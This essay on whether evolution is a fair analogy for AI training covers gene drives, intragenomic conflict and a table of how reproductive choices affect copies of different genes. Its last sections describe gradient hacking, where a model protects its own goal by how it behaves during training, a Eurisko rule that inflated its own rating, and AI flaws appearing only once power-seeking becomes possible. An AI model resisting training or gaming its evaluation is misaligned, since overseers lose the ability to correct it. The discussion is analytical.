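A critic replied with an example from intragenomic conflict. A strong gene drive would score almost perfectly on TekhneMakre's measure, as would a gene that cut a species from a million individuals to ten, as long as all ten carried it. The critic considered these evolutionary failures, and so took them as evidence that evolution does not optimise relative frequency. Another commenter accepted the result but kept the measure, arguing that gene drives do have very high fitness at the level of the gene and that selection does not act to prevent extinction. Other genes can raise their own fitness by stopping a drive,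 the commenter added, so one should expect suppressors "if that's easy enough to evolve".

The biology supports this answer, since the driving X chromosome of *Drosophila pseudoobscura* has wiped out laboratory populations. The qualification about suppressors is also justified, because the butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina* took a long time to suppress its male-killing bacterium.

TekhneMakre illustrated the difference between the two measures with two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of A makes everyone reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. Suppose a population is steady in size, A gives its carriers 10% more young than non-carriers, and A reduces everyone's reproduction by 20% once all of them have it. A spreads to the whole population, and each generation is then 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times the size of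 the last. If B gives its carriers 10% fewer young than non-carriers and raises everyone's reproduction by 20% when universal, a population of carriers would grow by 8% a generation. B disappears anyway, because wherever it is rare its carriers reproduce less than their neighbours.

Cannell replied that A might fail in the long run, since groups with too much of it would die out, and he pointed to the defences that genomes have evolved against mobile DNA. Groups can die out this way, but Leigh's parliament of genes could produce those defences without selection between groups. TekhneMakre answered that far more selection takes place between genes within a population than between species.

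The genes in a body have almost nothing to conflict over when it comes to Cannell's total, because one more man and one more woman add copies of every autosomal gene, of the X and Y chromosomes and of the mitochondrial genes. But selection does not track this total, as gene A shows, so a large human population is weak evidence that human motives match what selection favours. It is better evidence for the more modest claim that the mismatch has not yet been disastrous for the species.

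In a later dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre gave up part of the original claim. Evolution has no preferences about the long-run future, so strictly it makes no sense to call humans misaligned with it. TekhneMakre proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a capable planner that pursues another. The term applies even if the process doesn't want anything, but the process must have selected for something.

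### Choices that would spread nearly every gene

A commenter on *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* reduces the argument to two claims. The first is that if a learning process rewards X, the minds it produces may not want X. The second is that they may not want X even when they understand it and know that the process made them. Humans are the commenter's only example of the second claim.

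We can test the claims one gene at a time, with "copies of this gene" as the selected objective. A man today can understand what would spread his X chromosome, or the genes he inherited from his father. If his motives served even one of these, humans would have missed the organism's objective but met a gene's.

The table shows how two choices would change the expected number of copies of each kind of gene a man carries, based on the rules of inheritance. In the first, he donates sperm and has ten more children, five of each sex, whom other people raise without burdening him or his relatives. In the second, he has one fewer child so that a half-sister with the same mother can have three more.

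| Gene in the man | Ten more children by sperm donation | One child fewer, three more for his half-sister |
|---|---|---|
| Autosomal, parent of origin unknown | +5 | −1/8 |
| Autosomal, from his mother | +5 | +1/4 |
| Autosomal, from his father | +5 | −1/2 |
| X chromosome | +5 | +1/4 |
| Y chromosome | +5 | −1/2 |
| Mitochondrial | 0 | +3 |

Only his mitochondrial genes gain nothing from the sperm donation, and they lose nothing either.

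TekhneMakre points out in the dialogue that few men donate sperm. Cannell mentions men who go to great lengths to do it, and some who have committed felonies. They agree that individuals vary, but TekhneMakre thinks very few men are like this. Sperm donation gives every gene in the nuclei of a man's cells a chance to spread, but the ordinary man is indifferent to it.

Most of the examples in the argument from evolution are of this kind. A woman who could raise another child without harming her relatives, and chooses not to, passes up an expected half copy of each autosomal and X-linked gene and a whole copy of each mitochondrial one. Parents who put all their resources into one child when they could have raised four make a similar choice. According to *The Standard Analogy*, a piece about the same argument, parental love has drifted further from inclusive fitness in industrial societies because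 people now have more ways to put their children's well-being first.

Sotala's evidence about foragers limits these examples but doesn't change the result. If a mother can carry only one small child while travelling, a second birth too soon may leave her with fewer surviving children, in which case spacing births benefits all of her genes. Having fewer children therefore either harms all the genes concerned or benefits them all, and which one it does depends on how another child would affect the rest of the family, not on conflict between genes.

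As a harsher test, Soares asks his readers to imagine that someone will kill them and use their atoms to build a device that maximises the inclusive fitness of their particular genes. The builder would have to settle some conflicts between those genes, such as whether to produce mostly daughters, which favours genes on the X, or mostly sons, which favours genes on the Y. Almost any choice would leave far more copies of every gene than an ordinary life does, yet he expects people to find the prospect abhorrent.

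So critics of the analogy cannot use genetic conflict to explain these cases. Selection on a man's maternal, paternal and X-linked genes has long favoured having more surviving children when those children take nothing from his relatives. If human minds lack a general desire for this, genetic conflict is not the reason. More likely explanations are that thinking about fitness is difficult and takes resources. The commenter who discussed fur on Sotala's post notes that a dragonfly's brain is too small to understand fitness, and that a bigger one would not suit a dragonfly's life. The commenter thinks that humans who calculated their fitness would also have done worse for most of our history, because mistakes were too likely.

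Genetic conflict might have made a motive to maximise fitness a little harder to evolve. A brain that calculated fitness would need a weight for each relative, and selection on X-linked and autosomal genes favours different weights for a half-sister. But the brain would not need to compromise between those weights to value a healthy extra child that harmed nobody.

### Motives that may serve particular genes

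In the table's second choice, by contrast, helping his half-sister is a mistake in terms of the whole man's inclusive fitness, because an unimprinted gene loses an eighth of a copy. But the genes from his mother and those on his X chromosome gain. Someone who assumed a single objective would see his generosity as a failure of evolution to shape his motives properly, when selection on some of his genes might have favoured it.

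For contested motives like this one, there is no single distance between what people want and what evolution selected for, and Sotala's objection to the strong version of the argument holds. But few motives seem to be like this, since there is little evidence that imprinted genes influence adult motives. Yudkowsky's and Soares's examples, contraception and junk food, don't involve half-siblings or other people related through only one parent, over whom the kinship theory predicts the most conflict.

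Where genetic conflict exists, it may make evolution more like AI development. Sotala's contrast depends on developers using one criterion throughout. TekhneMakre describes people who keep whatever makes a model do something impressive, adjust it until it is useful and patch whatever looks bad. If that is accurate, the pressures on a model can also oppose each other. An organism whose genes benefit from different outcomes would then be a fair comparison for a model under mixed training, but a poor example of a single simple objective failing to take hold.

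The critics' stronger arguments concern the differences between evolution and training. In a review of the 2025 book, the philosopher Will MacAskill objects that evolution was not trying to make creatures that would pursue fitness in new environments, whereas developers will be trying to do the equivalent. They can test a model in settings designed to provoke bad behaviour and can partly inspect its workings. Defenders of the book answer that some flaws would appear only once an AI had options that no test can convincingly imitate, such as taking power. In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves discuss how AI differs from evolved species, writing that a model that learns to predict drunk people's conversation need not become drunk, and one that learns to imitate friendliness need not become friendly. None of these points depends on whether all the genes in the human body gain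 from the same outcomes.

### Meiotic drive inside a model

Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, compares meiotic drive to "gradient hacking", a mostly theoretical possibility in which a model, or part of one, keeps training from changing it. In one form, the whole model has its own goal and behaves during training in ways that protect it. In the other, some circuits persist simply because training cannot easily change them, for instance because changing them would worsen the model's score. Elmore likens these circuits to meiotic drivers. She argues that fair meiosis and the reshuffling of genes in each generation keep most genes working for the body, because a gene may have different partners in the next generation, and she sees no direct equivalent in gradient descent. She calls her account of the two forms speculation. The comparison is also incomplete, because a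 driver gains by displacing a rival copy from eggs or sperm, while a circuit that resists training only has to stay where it is. A commenter offered a closer match from Eurisko, an early-1980s program that rated its own rules of thumb. One rule earned a very high rating by listing itself as the discoverer of others. The commenter did not know of anything similar in a neural network.
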